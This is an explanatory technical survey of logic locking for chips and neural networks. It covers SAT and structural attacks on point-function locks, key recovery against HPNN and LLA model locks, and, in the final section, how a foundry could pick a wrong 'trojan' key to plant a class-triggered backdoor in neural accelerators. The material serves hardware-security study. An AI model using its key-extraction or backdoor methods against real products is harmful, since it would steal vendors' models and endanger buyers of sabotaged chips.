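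Every wrong key in the three-bit example fails on 101, so a single query on 101 rules them all out and ends the attack. An attacker choosing useful inputs at random would need about 4.4 queries on average, compared with seven for SARLock. Protecting more patterns makes a lucky query more likely. Liu and colleagues quote two formulas for SFLL-flex with $c$ protected patterns of $b$ specified bits each. The error rate of a wrong key is $c/2^b$, which counts only the protected patterns, and the chance of finding the key within $q$ queries is $q \cdot 2^{\lceil \log_2 c \rceil - b}$. When $c$ is a power of two, this chance is $q$ times the error rate, so if wrong keys fail on one input in a million, half a million queries give the attacker an even chance of finding the key.

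SFLL's protection against removal also depends on the number of patterns. With a single 64-bit pattern, the circuit that remains after removal is wrong on only one input in $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, an error rate most pirates would accept.

### The trade-off and its proof

Liu and colleagues set out to show that no lock can escape this conflict. They define the error rate of an input, $\gamma(x)$, as the fraction of wrong keys that fail on it. Write $W$ for the set of wrong keys and $X$ for the set of inputs. The main step is to count the crosses in a table like the one for SARLock in two ways. Counting down the columns gives the errors of each key, and counting along the rows gives the keys that fail on each input. Both counts must give the same total, so the two averages are equal:

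$$\bar e = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{k \in W} e(k) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \gamma(x) = \bar\gamma.$$

An average query eliminates at most $\bar\gamma\,|W|$ wrong keys, and the attack has to eliminate all $|W|$ of them. The expected number of queries $\lambda$ therefore satisfies

$$E[\lambda] \geq \frac{|W|}{\bar\gamma\,|W|} = \frac{1}{\bar e}.$$

The bound assumes that the solver's queries are no better than random draws from all inputs, which isn't quite true. Three-bit SARLock has an average error rate of 1/8, so the bound requires at least eight queries, but seven are enough because the solver never wastes one on 101. With long keys this makes almost no difference. An attacker who can guess which inputs are special gains much more, since a single well-chosen query defeats SFLL with one protected pattern.

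The inequality guarantees that a lock with a low error rate needs many queries, but it doesn't establish a full trade-off, because a lock with a high average error rate could also need many. A standard counting argument gives a limit in the other direction. Suppose every wrong key fails on at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. Each wrong key then survives $q$ random queries with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^q$. With $m$ key bits, fewer than one wrong key is expected to survive once $q$ exceeds about $0.69\,m/\varepsilon$. For a 128-bit key and an error rate of at least 1%, about 9,000 random queries are enough to single out the correct key, though computing it from the answers may still be hard.

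A lock that takes an extremely large number of queries to break must therefore have at least some wrong keys that produce errors on very few inputs. The average error rate across all wrong keys can still be high, and designers tried to make use of this.

### Keys that are good enough

Shamsi, Meade and colleagues (2019) observe in *On the Approximation Resiliency of Logic Locking and IC Camouflaging Schemes* that none of the SAT-resistant locks produced enough errors, so designers combined most of them with older, high-error locks. If a chip has 64 ordinary XOR key bits and a 64-bit SARLock, a random wrong key ruins the output, and finding the exact key still takes about $10^{19}$ queries.

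An attacker doesn't need the exact key. *AppSAT*, an attack built by Shamsi, Li and colleagues (2017), looks for an approximate one. It runs the SAT attack and pauses periodically to test its current candidate key on random inputs. If the outputs differ from the oracle's, it adds those inputs to the constraints and continues. It stops when the candidate's measured error rate is below a chosen target. In the example, ordinary queries soon determine the 64 XOR bits, and the SARLock bits hardly matter because a wrong SARLock half would have only about a one in 20 trillion chance of failing any of a million random tests.

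A related attack, Double-DIP, uses only queries that each eliminate at least two keys, as Tambe, Lodge and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking*. Once the XOR bits are settled, no query can eliminate more than one key in the SARLock half. When the solver finds no more queries that eliminate two or more keys, the attacker therefore knows that the XOR bits are correct.

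Whether an approximate key is good enough depends on what the chip is used for. A million random tests without an error give 95% confidence that the error rate is below about three in a million. A circuit that performs a billion operations a second could still make up to 3,000 mistakes a second, which would ruin a bank's ledger but might not change any of an image classifier's answers. Random tests also can't rule out that the remaining errors all fall on inputs somebody cares about, which makes a trojan key possible.

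The attacker can also keep a wrong key and add a small circuit that recognises the few bad inputs and corrects the output, which is called a bypass attack. This is easy with SARLock because keys 010 and 011 disagree only on inputs 010 and 011. The solver finds these inputs immediately, and the oracle supplies the right outputs. With SFLL, both keys also fail on the protected pattern 101, but they give the same wrong output, so comparing them doesn't reveal the pattern. *SAT-based Bit-flipping Attack on Logic Encryptions* (2018) applies the bypass attack to combined locks. It separates the two groups of key bits, uses the ordinary SAT attack on the high-error part and bypasses the rest.

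In *On the Impossibility of Approximation-Resilient Circuit Locking*, Shamsi, Pan and Jin (2019) analyze the question formally and conclude that approximation-resilient locking is impossible. Designers who accept this conclusion can still try to choose which errors remain.

### Errors on the inputs that matter

Liu and colleagues tested how much damage nearly correct keys do to real programs. They simulated a 32-bit 80386 processor with a locked multiplier, and ran nine general programs from the PARSEC benchmark suite and neural networks for five image datasets. When the multiplier received an input that the wrong key corrupts, the simulator replaced its output with a random value. They found that, to visibly reduce accuracy in the most error-tolerant workloads, SFLL had to protect so many patterns that the SAT attack needed at most about 1,000 queries, which take minutes.

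Their own lock, Strong Anti-SAT, concentrates the errors on a small set of critical inputs. It adds a stage in front of the Anti-SAT functions that divides the wrong keys evenly among the critical inputs, so that every wrong key fails on at least one of them. Any other input fails under only one wrong key in $2^n$, where $n$ is the number of input bits. If the solver picks its queries at random, the expected number for $c$ critical inputs is

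$$E[\lambda] = \frac{2^n + c}{2}.$$

With three input bits and two critical inputs, half the wrong keys fail on one critical input and half on the other, and the attack needs five queries on average. Splitting the critical inputs among several blocks raises this average. With $l$ blocks, $n$ input bits and $c$ critical inputs, it is $(l \cdot 2^n + c)/(l+1)$.

Most neural networks have similar distributions of weights, with many values near zero, and Liu and colleagues used this similarity to choose critical inputs for them. They corrupted one weight value at a time and picked values whose corruption seriously reduced accuracy. For the nine general programs, they chose arbitrarily among the multiplier inputs that occurred in all of them.

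In tests with 14 input bits and up to four critical inputs, the number of queries was close to the formulas' predictions, which are 8,194 for four critical inputs in one block and 13,108 for four critical inputs in four blocks. Going from four to 32 critical inputs made Strong Anti-SAT slightly harder to attack and SFLL easier. Wrong keys for both locks disrupted the general programs and reduced the networks' accuracy to a similar degree, as expected, since both locks used the same critical inputs. The advantage of Strong Anti-SAT is that the SAT attack takes longer. On average, Strong Anti-SAT needed 1.9% more area than SFLL and made the circuit 0.9% slower.

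The simulation may overestimate the damage, because it produced a random product where a real wrong key might flip only one bit. An error in the product's lowest bit would hardly affect a neural network, though one in the highest bit could.

A bigger problem is that the formula assumes the attacker doesn't know the critical inputs. Every wrong key fails on at least one of them, so querying those few inputs eliminates every wrong key. With four critical inputs, the attack would take four queries instead of thousands. An attacker could run popular networks in simulation, list the most common multiplier inputs and query those first. Liu and colleagues consider an attacker who uses the scan chain to observe which inputs occur, and reply that the designer can scramble the scan chain or disable it before the chip is sold. But either measure would also stop most SAT attacks, so a designer who could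 rely on it would have little need for this kind of lock.

Strong Anti-SAT has the same weakness to removal as Anti-SAT. The robust version therefore uses SFLL's idea: it makes the original circuit give wrong outputs on the critical inputs, and the lock corrects those outputs under the correct key. This stripping protects better against removal than SFLL with arbitrary patterns, because the circuit left after removal fails on inputs that programs use frequently. The robust version behaves identically to the plain one under every key, so the same formulas apply, and it needs only 0.7% more area than SFLL.

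### Finding the secret in the gates

The query counts don't apply to an attacker who studies the lock's gates. By 2020, researchers had recovered keys from SFLL-HD by analysing traces it left in the circuit. Another version, SFLL-rem, removes logic for the protected pattern instead of adding any. It withstood attacks in an international locking competition but was later broken.

In *Hide & Seek*, Patnaik, Limaye and Sinanoglu (2022) attacked 14 point-function locks, including SARLock, Anti-SAT, three types of SFLL and Strong Anti-SAT. They tested 30,000 locked circuits, mostly with 128-bit or 256-bit keys, and recovered every key. Nobody had previously recovered keys from nine of these locks. Even on a circuit with about 238,000 gates, the attack took less than 25 minutes on average.

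One attack on SARLock and SFLL uses the same kind of factory test software as the 2012 attack on key gates. Such a circuit contains a gate that outputs 1 only for the secret pattern. To check whether that gate is stuck at 0, the software has to find an input that should make it output 1, and the secret pattern is the only one. The attacker runs the software on each suspicious gate, looks for one with exactly as many test inputs as there are protected patterns, and reads the key from those inputs. In one example, the circuit is altered for the input 1001, and the software returns 1001 as the test input for one of its internal wires.

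Anti-SAT and its relatives contain no secret pattern, but in every circuit of this kind that Patnaik and colleagues tested, the lock's gates remained separate from the rest of the design. The attacker extracts the lock and finds the pairs of key bits, one from each half of the key, that are combined with the same input bit. The attacker can then tell from the gate types and inverters on their paths whether the two bits in each pair must be equal or opposite. Any key that satisfies all these relations is correct.

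On average, this analysis of the gates recovered 94.5% of the key bits without an oracle. In the main tests with 128-bit keys, it never missed more than nine bits, and the SAT attack found those in at most 512 queries. The results depended on the synthesis software. Patnaik and colleagues needed no oracle for most of the locks when they built the circuits with ABC, an academic program. Commercial software mixed the lock more thoroughly with the surrounding circuit, which left more bits to find with an oracle. With one commercial set-up, the attack needed an oracle for 78% of the circuits protected by CAC-DTL, an SFLL-like lock.

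### SCONE and keystream locks

SCONE, which Han and colleagues presented in 2025, is a newer relative of SFLL designed to give the attacker more inputs to search. It adds $m$ inputs to the $n$ original ones and computes each added input as an XOR of some of the originals. This was supposed to increase the number of input patterns from $2^n$ to $2^{n+m}$.

Saha, Nabeel and colleagues (2026) show in *Security Analysis for SCONE Logic Locking* that the increase isn't real. Suppose a circuit has three inputs and two extra ones, $e_1 = x_1 \oplus x_2$ and $e_2 = x_2 \oplus x_3$. Five independent bits would have 32 patterns, but here the first three bits determine the other two, so only eight patterns can occur.

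When the encoder is part of the chip, an attacker with the netlist can also work out its rules by simulating it on $n$ suitably different inputs and solving a system of linear equations. Saha and colleagues recovered the exact rules in every test on ten standard circuits. The largest, with 6,666 inputs and 400 extra ones, took about six hours, and an ARM Cortex-M0 processor with 400 extra inputs took under four minutes. Recovering the rules removes the layer that SCONE added but doesn't reveal the key, so the attacker still has to deal with the SFLL-style lock underneath. For the other version of SCONE, which does the encoding outside the chip, Saha and colleagues confirmed that the extra inputs add no search space but didn't recover the rules.

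They propose repairing the lock by adding an AND of two inputs to each rule, which makes the equations non-linear. In tests on 14 circuits, the repaired lock withstood their own attack, the SAT attack and four structural attacks. The tests didn't include the attacks from *Hide & Seek*. The original objection still applies, because the inputs completely determine the extra bits whether or not the rule is linear.

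STREAMLOCK, also from 2026, uses a 128-bit key to generate a keystream, a fresh set of bits at each clock tick, and XORs these bits with the circuit's outputs. With a wrong key, about half the output bits are wrong, so the lock has no nearly correct keys. The usual SAT attack doesn't apply, because the output no longer depends only on the current input and the key.

Tambe and colleagues, who include STREAMLOCK's designers, found that a foundry could bypass this version without cryptanalysis. They read the wires just before the keystream gates in three standard circuits and got the right output on all 432 test inputs. They then moved the keystream gates to wires inside the circuit, where some of them affect others. Reading each wire before its gate now gave the wrong output on 99 of 100 test inputs for the largest circuit. But recalculating the logic step by step, with each corrected value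 passed to the next gate, restored the right output on all 100. The attacker has to know where the gates are. The largest circuit has about $10^{45}$ possible placements, but Tambe and colleagues concede that anyone who knows their placement method can repeat it to find the gates.

A wider circuit exposes more of the keystream to an attacker. The largest circuit exposed 22 keystream bits per tick, and a solver recovered the 128-bit key from eight ticks of data in 1.3 seconds. Tambe and colleagues therefore limited the circuit to seven different bits per tick, reusing them where necessary. The solver then returned wrong keys when given up to ten ticks of data and timed out when given twelve.

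This is weak evidence for the limit. Twelve ticks give 84 bits, too few to determine a 128-bit key, which would take at least 19 ticks. The solver also had only 60 seconds, whereas Tan and colleagues list earlier experiments that gave the SAT attack ten or 48 hours. Finally, the test assumes the attacker already knows the correct values on the internal wires. Such an attacker can already copy the design and would need the key only to unlock extra chips.

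### What remains unbroken

The security proofs for point-function locks have mostly held up. Patnaik and colleagues found no error in them and say that they cover attackers who only send queries to a working chip. Such an attacker still has no practical way to recover the exact key of a 64-bit SARLock, or to find SFLL's protected pattern if it is random and long. But the proofs don't cover a foundry, which can examine every gate.

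Chhotaray and Shrimpton blame the field's use of the term "provable security". The field had no formal definition of what a lock should achieve, so SFLL-HD could be called provably secure because it resisted particular attacks. They quote Sirone and Subramanyan, who broke SFLL-HD in 2019 and concluded that "all logic locking schemes appear to be vulnerable to attack".

Robust Strong Anti-SAT isn't among the 14 locks in *Hide & Seek*. Its altered circuit has critical inputs built into it, much like SFLL's protected patterns, so the attack with factory test software might well work on it. Until someone tries it, the lock's resistance to attacks other than queries and simple removal is unknown.

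Patnaik and colleagues also found a few protected patterns that merged unusually well with the surrounding circuit. In one case, their analysis recovered only 35 bits of a 64-bit pattern. The SAT attack might then need up to half a billion queries to find the other 29. That is a lot for a chip with a slow scan chain, but far fewer than the $10^{19}$ implied by the key length. A designer could look for patterns that merge even better, but nobody has an efficient way to find them.

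## Locks made for neural networks and their accelerators

Neural networks tolerate occasional arithmetic errors, so a pirate could probably sell an accelerator with a point-function lock even without the correct key. Several groups have designed locks for neural networks so that a wrong key should do far more damage. Most of these locks protect the trained network rather than the chip.

### Locking a chip and locking a model

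A company can lock the gates of an accelerator it designs, like those of any other chip. A wrong key then makes the chip miscalculate whatever network it runs.

A company that trains a network has to share the weights with the customers or cloud service that will run it, and anyone who has the weights can copy them. To control who can use those copies, the company can publish weights that work properly only on hardware holding a secret key.

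| | Locked circuit | Locked model |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | The chip's design | The trained weights |
| Main adversary | Foundry, or somebody who takes a chip apart | Customer, cloud host, or anyone who downloads the weights |
| What the adversary has | The netlist, and perhaps an unlocked chip | The weights, and perhaps a licensed chip to query |
| What a wrong key damages | Every network the chip runs | Only networks locked with a different key |
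| Examples | SARLock, SFLL, Strong Anti-SAT | HPNN, NN-Lock, LLA |

The literature often mixes locks that protect accelerators against an untrusted foundry with locks that protect published weights. Xu and colleagues, for example, include Hardware Protected Neural Network (HPNN), which protects published weights, in their discussion of locking accelerators against a foundry. The mixing may be partly because two of HPNN's three designers also worked on Strong Anti-SAT.

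HPNN does little to stop a foundry from overproducing chips. As the next section explains, its key bits determine where the hardware reverses a sign, and a key of all zeros reverses nothing. A foundry could load that key into its extra chips and sell them as ordinary accelerators, although they couldn't run the locked models properly.

### HPNN

Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020) introduced HPNN in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*. It selects some neurons in the hidden layers, those between the input and the output, and gives each one a key bit. When the bit is 1, the hardware reverses the sign of the neuron's total before applying the nonlinear function:

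$$x_i^{(l)} = f\!\left((-1)^{k_i}\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}^{(l)}\,x_j^{(l-1)} + b_i^{(l)}\Big)\right).$$

The vendor chooses the key first and trains the network with these reversals in place, so the weights come out right for that key.

The neuron from the earlier example had inputs 1, 2 and 3, weights 0.5, −1 and 1, and a bias of −0.5. Its total was 1.0, which ReLU left unchanged. If its key bit is 1, the published weights have to be −0.5, 1 and −1, and the bias 0.5, which makes the total −1.0. Licensed hardware reverses the sign to get 1.0, but other hardware passes −1.0 to ReLU, which outputs 0.

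Chakraborty and colleagues report that using a locked network without the key lowered its accuracy by 73.22% to 80.17%, depending on the network and dataset. In later tests on larger networks, the drop was much smaller.

Goldstein, Patil and colleagues object in *Preventing DNN Model IP Theft via Hardware Obfuscation* (2021) that a vendor who wants a separate key for each customer would have to retrain every model for each key. The formula suggests that the vendor could avoid this, because reversing the signs of a neuron's weights and bias exactly cancels a key bit of 1. The vendor could train the network once without a key and then reverse the signs of different neurons for each customer. A thief who learned the key could reverse those signs again, and the network would then run on any hardware.

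A thief without the key can try fine-tuning, which means training the stolen network further. Chakraborty and colleagues say that HPNN withstands this. A thief with enough data for fine-tuning could also train a new network from scratch, so the stolen weights are useful only to the extent that starting from them works better.

### How to recover an HPNN key

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) showed in *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks* that an attacker can find the key. The attacker has the published weights and can send any input to a licensed chip and read its output scores, but needs no training data. The researchers didn't use the SAT attack, because a whole network involves too much real-number arithmetic to solve all at once.

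The attack uses the sharp bend in ReLU, which a neuron reaches when its total is exactly zero. Reversing the sign of zero changes nothing, so the attacker can find the bend from the published weights without knowing the neuron's key bit. The bend's location does depend on the key bits of earlier layers, so the attacker works through the network one layer at a time. For each locked neuron:

1. The attacker picks a random straight line through the space of possible inputs and follows it until the neuron's total changes sign. Repeated halving then finds the point where the total is zero. This uses only the published weights.
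2. The attacker calculates a small change to the input that alters this neuron's total but no other total in the same layer.
3. The attacker queries the licensed chip at the bend and slightly to either side. If the key bit is 0, the output changes only on the side where the published weights give a positive total. If it is 1, the output changes only on the other side.

Suppose a network has two inputs and two hidden neurons, with totals $z_1 = x_1 + x_2 - 1$ and $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$ under the published weights. The network's output is three times the first activation plus the second. At the input (0.7, 0.3), $z_1$ is 0 and $z_2$ is 0.4. Raising both inputs by 0.05 raises $z_1$ to 0.1 without changing $z_2$. If the first key bit is 0, the first activation rises to 0.1 and the network's output rises by 0.3. If the bit is 1, the hardware turns 0.1 into −0.1, ReLU returns 0 and the network's output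 stays the same. The second key bit doesn't affect this test, because $z_2$ is the same before and after.

Sometimes no change to the input affects only one neuron. This can happen when a layer has more neurons than an earlier one, or when many earlier neurons are outputting 0. The attacker then has to learn the remaining key bits by training. They replace each unknown sign with a number between −1 and 1, keep all the weights fixed, and train these numbers until the network's outputs match the licensed chip's on random inputs. The sign of each trained number gives a guess for the key bit.

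A single wrong guess would spoil the attack on later layers, so the attacker checks the guesses before going on. The attacker uses them and the published weights to predict where the next layer's neurons have bends, then queries the chip around those places to see whether its output bends there. If most of the bends are missing, the attacker flips the least certain bits, first singly and then in combinations, until the check succeeds.

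Li and colleagues tried this on four networks with three key lengths each. The table gives the results for the shortest and longest keys.

| Network and test data | Key bits | Accuracy with correct key | Accuracy with random wrong keys | Queries to recover the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network with two hidden layers, MNIST digits | 32 | 98.1% | 27.6% | 156 |
| | 128 | 98.1% | 7.5% | 444 |
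| LeNet, MNIST digits | 32 | 99.0% | 86.7% | 1,166 |
| | 128 | 99.0% | 16.4% | 1,464 |
| ResNet with 18 layers, CIFAR-10 | 64 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 17,296 |
| | 196 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 122,744 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 64 | 98.9% | 98.7% | 12,864 |
| | 196 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 95,808 |

The attack recovered every key bit in all 12 tests, and the slowest took less than two hours on one workstation. On the simplest network, each extra key bit required exactly three queries, one at the bend and one on either side. Learning alone didn't work on the two larger networks, where it got only 55% to 59% of the key bits right with 10,000 queries, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

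HPNN's small effect on accuracy is at least as serious a weakness as its vulnerability to the attack. On ResNet and the vision transformer, a random wrong key lowered accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points, so a thief could use the stolen model without looking for the key. This is probably because 196 locked neurons are a tiny part of such a network. Locking many more would presumably lower accuracy further, but Li and colleagues didn't test that.

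Li and colleagues conclude that HPNN-style locks are insecure on deep networks. They argue that this would still hold if a designer replaced the sign reversal with another operation, let the key alter a single weight or bias, or put the key bits in other types of layer. In their view, each variant reduces to a problem their attack can handle, but their experiments cover only HPNN.

The test conditions also somewhat favored the attacker. The networks all used ReLU, which meant modifying the vision transformer, and they ran in software that returns precise scores. A real accelerator that rounds its numbers to eight bits might hide the tiny changes the attack looks for, and a service that returns only the winning class would hide more. Such limits would make the attack harder, but a vendor would be unwise to rely on them. Li and colleagues suggest putting key bits in the accelerator's computing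 units, where each bit could affect many more calculations.

### Encrypting or rearranging the weights

*Deep-Lock* (Alam, Saha and colleagues, 2020) encrypts each weight with its own key, derived from a master key. The encryption uses an S-box, a substitution table of the kind found in ciphers such as AES. With a wrong master key, the weights decrypt to nonsense and the network classifies at random. The vendor doesn't need to retrain the network. Alam and colleagues published an extended version, *NN-Lock*, in 2022.

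The attack on HPNN doesn't carry over directly to this kind of lock, because it needs published weights that are correct apart from some signs, and encrypted weights don't show where any neuron's bend is. The drawback of encryption is that the hardware has to decrypt every weight before using it, and a large network has billions.

Goldstein and colleagues leave the weights readable but put some of them in the wrong place. Their networks use filters, which are small grids of weights that slide across a picture to detect a feature. Each key bit determines whether two filters, or two rows or columns of weights, swap places. On three networks trained to recognise photographs, swapping filters with a 32-bit key lowered accuracy by 17% to 62%. Swapping rows or columns lowered it by at most 2% with keys of up to 64 bits, and by up to 10% with 128 bits.

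A network with swapped filters picks some classes far too often, which could alert a thief to the lock. Goldstein and colleagues therefore propose using the weaker swaps for a "stealth" mode, in which a wrong key lowers accuracy but each class still comes up about as often as it should. The thief would use or sell a bad model without realising it, and an honest customer whose chip held a wrong key wouldn't notice either.

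In tests by Goldstein and colleagues, the mode was stealthy only when it did little harm. Row and column swaps alone barely reduced accuracy or changed how often the network predicted each class, with a disturbance below 1.7% on the measure they used. A mixture of 20 filter swaps and 108 row swaps lowered accuracy by 18% to 35%, but the disturbance reached 18.48%. That is no better than the 18% they measured for HPNN, although that test used a much smaller network with only ten classes.

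Goldstein and colleagues also attacked their own lock with the kind of bit-flipping search that Plaza and Markov had used on circuits. After 1,000 trials, the mixed lock still reduced the attacker's accuracy, but by at most 8.8%. The team counts this as resistance because the attack never reached full accuracy. But many pirates would be satisfied with a model that good, and the attack needs only labelled pictures, not a licensed chip.

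### LLA

*LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) extends model locking to large language models. The team includes all four people who broke HPNN. They object that the work on HPNN and NN-Lock doesn't show how a general-purpose accelerator would run a locked model, and that such locks lose their effect as models grow. Removing a quarter of the layers from Llama2-13B lowers its performance only slightly, so reversing a few signs is unlikely to lower it much.

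LLA therefore targets outliers, a few unusually large values that these models depend on heavily. In Llama-7B, suppressing six of the largest outliers harms the model more than deleting hundreds of thousands of ordinary weights.

A language model is a stack of similar blocks, each including a feed-forward part with two weight matrices. The first matrix expands the list of numbers that represents a piece of text, a nonlinear function turns the results into activations, and the second matrix shrinks the list again. LLA places all its key bits between the activations and the second matrix of a single block. It changes a finished model in three steps.

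First, the designer chooses the neurons to protect. Random inputs reveal the first block whose output contains outliers, which Li and colleagues define as features more than five times the average size. The designer then gives each neuron $j$ in that block a score,

$$s_j = \bar u_j \sum_{i \in O} |W_{ji}|,$$

where $\bar u_j$ is the average size of the neuron's activation, $W_{ji}$ is the weight that connects it to output feature $i$, and $O$ is the set of outlier features. Neurons with the highest scores contribute most to the outliers.

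Next, the designer rotates the activations of these neurons, which replaces each value with a mixture of all of them. Without this step an attacker could find the few neurons that matter and put only those back in place. The rotation uses a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all 1 or −1 before scaling, with some signs reversed at random. For four activations it might be

$$R = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 1 & 1\\ 1 & 1 & 1 & -1\\ 1 & -1 & -1 & -1\\ 1 & 1 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

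This turns the activations (8, 3, 2, −1) into (6, −4, 5, 1), so the outlier 8 no longer stands out so clearly.

Finally, the designer adds a shuffle that depends on the key. Write $u$ for the row of activations, $K$ for the matrix that shuffles them and $W$ for the original second matrix. The designer publishes $\tilde W = K^{\top} R^{\top} W$ in place of $W$. The accelerator rotates the activations, shuffles them according to its key and multiplies by the published matrix. With the correct key everything cancels:

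$$u\,R\,K\,\tilde W = u\,R\,K\,K^{\top} R^{\top} W = u\,W.$$

With a wrong key, the shuffle doesn't cancel. If the first two rotated values end up swapped, the second matrix in effect receives (−2, 3, −8, −1) instead of (8, 3, 2, −1). The outlier moves to another neuron's position and changes sign.

A small network of switches at the output of the systolic array performs the shuffle. Each switch has one key bit, which determines whether two signals pass straight through or swap. LLA normally shuffles neurons in groups of 16, which takes 3.5 key bits per neuron, so a key of 7,168 bits covers 2,048 neurons. Each group has 56 key bits but only about $2^{44}$ possible orders, because different switch settings can produce the same order.

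The switches keep the signals in their original order for every other calculation, so the accelerator runs ordinary models normally. Despite its name, LLA therefore locks models and doesn't stop a foundry from selling extra accelerators for other uses.

### How well LLA worked

Li and colleagues tested LLA on four language models from Nvidia's Minitron family, two with about 4 billion weights and two with about 8 billion. They measured performance partly with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which the original models scored between 54.6% and 65.2%. Random wrong keys made all four models unusable at every key length tested. With HPNN, wrong keys did only slight damage in most of the same tests.

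They then tried to recover the shuffle by training, with a licensed model's outputs as the target. Each attempt could run for up to two hours, and they reported the best of three. The attack returned at most 86% of the protected neurons to their original positions when there were 256 of them, and at most 38% when there were 8,192. When they replaced the shuffle with HPNN's sign reversals and kept the rest of LLA, the attack recovered all the key bits for one of the models under several settings.

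The result for 256 neurons is not very reassuring. If 86% are in the right place, about 36 are wrong, or roughly two in each group of 16. On large networks, the attack on HPNN relied mostly on checking and correcting guesses, and a similar step might correct the remaining errors here. Li and colleagues argue that LLA resists that attack because the locked layer is wider than the model's internal representation, and because the rotation ties the key bits together. The extra width rules out moving one neuron at a time, but the attack on HPNN had other steps for that situation. The rotation is a better reason, since it prevents an attacker from solving for a few key bits separately. They don't report testing LLA against the full attack.

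The added computation is small. Li and colleagues report less than 0.1% for a 7,168-bit key, but that key covers 2,048 neurons, and the 38% figure is for 8,192. If the accelerator performs the rotation as an ordinary matrix multiplication, the work grows with the square of the number of neurons, so the stronger 8,192-neuron setting could require up to 16 times as much added computation, or less than about 1.6%.

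Li and colleagues concede that LLA is less effective on very small models, which lack prominent outliers. They also concede that an attacker with enough computing power could replace the whole locked block by distillation, which means training a substitute until the model's outputs match those of a licensed copy.

Distillation may be easier than this suggests. The first matrix of the locked block and the rest of the model are public and intact, so the thief would only have to relearn the block's second matrix. In the smallest model, that matrix has 3,072 × 9,216 entries, about 28 million of the model's roughly 4 billion weights. Li and colleagues say that fine-tuning with a wrong key can take more resources than training from scratch, but they give no experiment to support this, and a thief who replaces the matrix doesn't need a key.

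### Wrong keys that ruin everything

Apart from the stealth mode, these locks aim to make every wrong key ruin nearly all of the network's outputs. A point-function lock slows the SAT attack by making each wrong key ruin very few outputs, so a lock with widespread errors can't get its security this way. A network's output scores also give an attacker more information than the single bits of a small circuit. The designers therefore have to rely on the key being hard to calculate from the outputs. HPNN's key turned out not to be hard to calculate, and the evidence so far that LLA's is hard consists of a handful of two-hour attacks.

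Widespread errors should also make a lock less useful for sabotage, because a buyer would quickly notice a chip that fails on everything. But nobody appears to have searched HPNN, NN-Lock or LLA for trojan keys, which would make a network misclassify one class of inputs and little else. Xu and colleagues searched only simulated point-function-style locks. They left locks with other error patterns for future work.

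HPNN looks like the most promising of the three for such a search. On ResNet, random 196-bit keys lowered average accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. Completely disabling one of the ten classes would have lowered it by about ten points, so typical random keys don't do this. But there are about $10^{59}$ keys, and an attacker would choose one deliberately. Li and colleagues' method for learning key bits already trains a key while leaving the weights fixed, and an attacker could give it a different target.

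LLA would probably be harder to misuse. Li and colleagues tried 100 random keys on one model and all of them degraded it badly, but this is weak evidence about keys that differ from the correct one in only a few switches, which might leave the model working. But the rotation mixes all the protected neurons together, so even one misplaced signal would slightly disturb all of them, and an attacker would struggle to confine the damage to one kind of input.

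A designer could also build a lock that slows the accelerator without changing its outputs. A wrong key would make the chip fetch data so inefficiently that it would be too slow to be worth selling, but its answers would still be correct. Comparing them with an oracle's would therefore reveal nothing about the key, and no wrong key could cause a misclassification.

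## How a wrong key can create a backdoor in a neural accelerator

A foundry that attacks a locked chip usually wants the correct key, or one that works well enough for it to sell chips made beyond the design house's order. In the attack Xu and colleagues describe, the foundry instead unlocks the extra accelerators with a trojan key and sells them through unauthorised dealers. The chips classify almost everything correctly, so buyers have little reason to suspect them, but anyone who knows the trigger class can exploit them later. Their examples are a face recogniser that controls entry to a building and a car that reads traffic signs.

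A wrong key for a point-function lock corrupts the output for only a few inputs, and the key determines which ones. If the lock is inside a neuron, a suitable wrong key can make that neuron respond so strongly to one kind of picture that it outweighs the rest of the network, as in a neural trojan.

The foundry has to use distinctions the network already makes, so the trigger is a whole class, such as one person's face or one type of sign. The foundry can't invent a trigger such as a pair of glasses, because somebody would have to train the network to react to them.

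This makes the attack in the building example harder than it looks. The classes of a face recogniser are the people it was trained to identify, so an intruder would have to be one of them and be mistaken for somebody with more access. That requires a targeted attack, in which the foundry also chooses which wrong answer the accelerator gives, and targeted attacks hardly worked in tests. An untargeted attack, which can produce any wrong answer, is enough to make a car misread a stop sign.

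### What the foundry needs

Xu and colleagues assume the foundry has the two standard resources, the locked netlist and an oracle with an open scan chain. For a pure point-function lock, the netlist nearly reveals the intended circuit, since almost every key produces the right output on any given input. The foundry therefore needs the oracle mainly to learn about the neural network running on it.

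They also assume that somebody loads the network onto the compromised chips, and describe three ways this could happen. The foundry doesn't change the network's weights in any of them. The last column of the table is an inference about how the foundry could know the network when it chooses the key.

| Who loads the network | Example | How the foundry could know it beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| End user | A company loads a network it has licensed | The same network runs on a chip the foundry can buy |
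| Foundry | It loads a copy taken from an oracle | It already has the copy |
| Distributor | A dishonest test facility loads the network before resale | The facility cooperates, or the network is already on sale |

The first case is the most doubtful. A trojan key has to suit a particular network, and the foundry doesn't have access to a private network that a company loads itself. Xu and colleagues point out that designers often build custom accelerators around a specific network architecture, but two networks with the same architecture can have completely different weights.

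The foundry must also get the chosen key into the chips. With simple locking this should be easy, because the extra chips leave the factory with an empty key memory. An EPIC chip accepts only encrypted keys, so the foundry would first have to alter the masks. Xu and colleagues don't discuss this step.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a designer has locked one hidden neuron whose normal output is $v$. A wrong key sets a position $k$, and the neuron outputs 20 whenever $v$ is within 0.5 of $k$. Otherwise it outputs $v$. The correct key turns this error off. The neuron contributes to the score for class B with a weight of 0.4 and has no effect on the scores for the other classes.

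For pictures of class C, the neuron's value is between 5 and 6, and the other neurons give C a score of 6 and B a score of 2. With the correct key, B's total is between 4.0 and 4.4, so C wins. For pictures of class D, the neuron's value is between 2 and 3, and the other neurons give D a score of 7 and B a score of 1.

| Position $k$ | Corrupted values | Result for class C pictures | Result for class D pictures |
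|---|---|---|---|
| None (correct key) | None | C wins | D wins |
| 5.5 | 5 to 6 | B wins, 10 to 6 | D wins |
| 9 | 8.5 to 9.5 | C wins | D wins |
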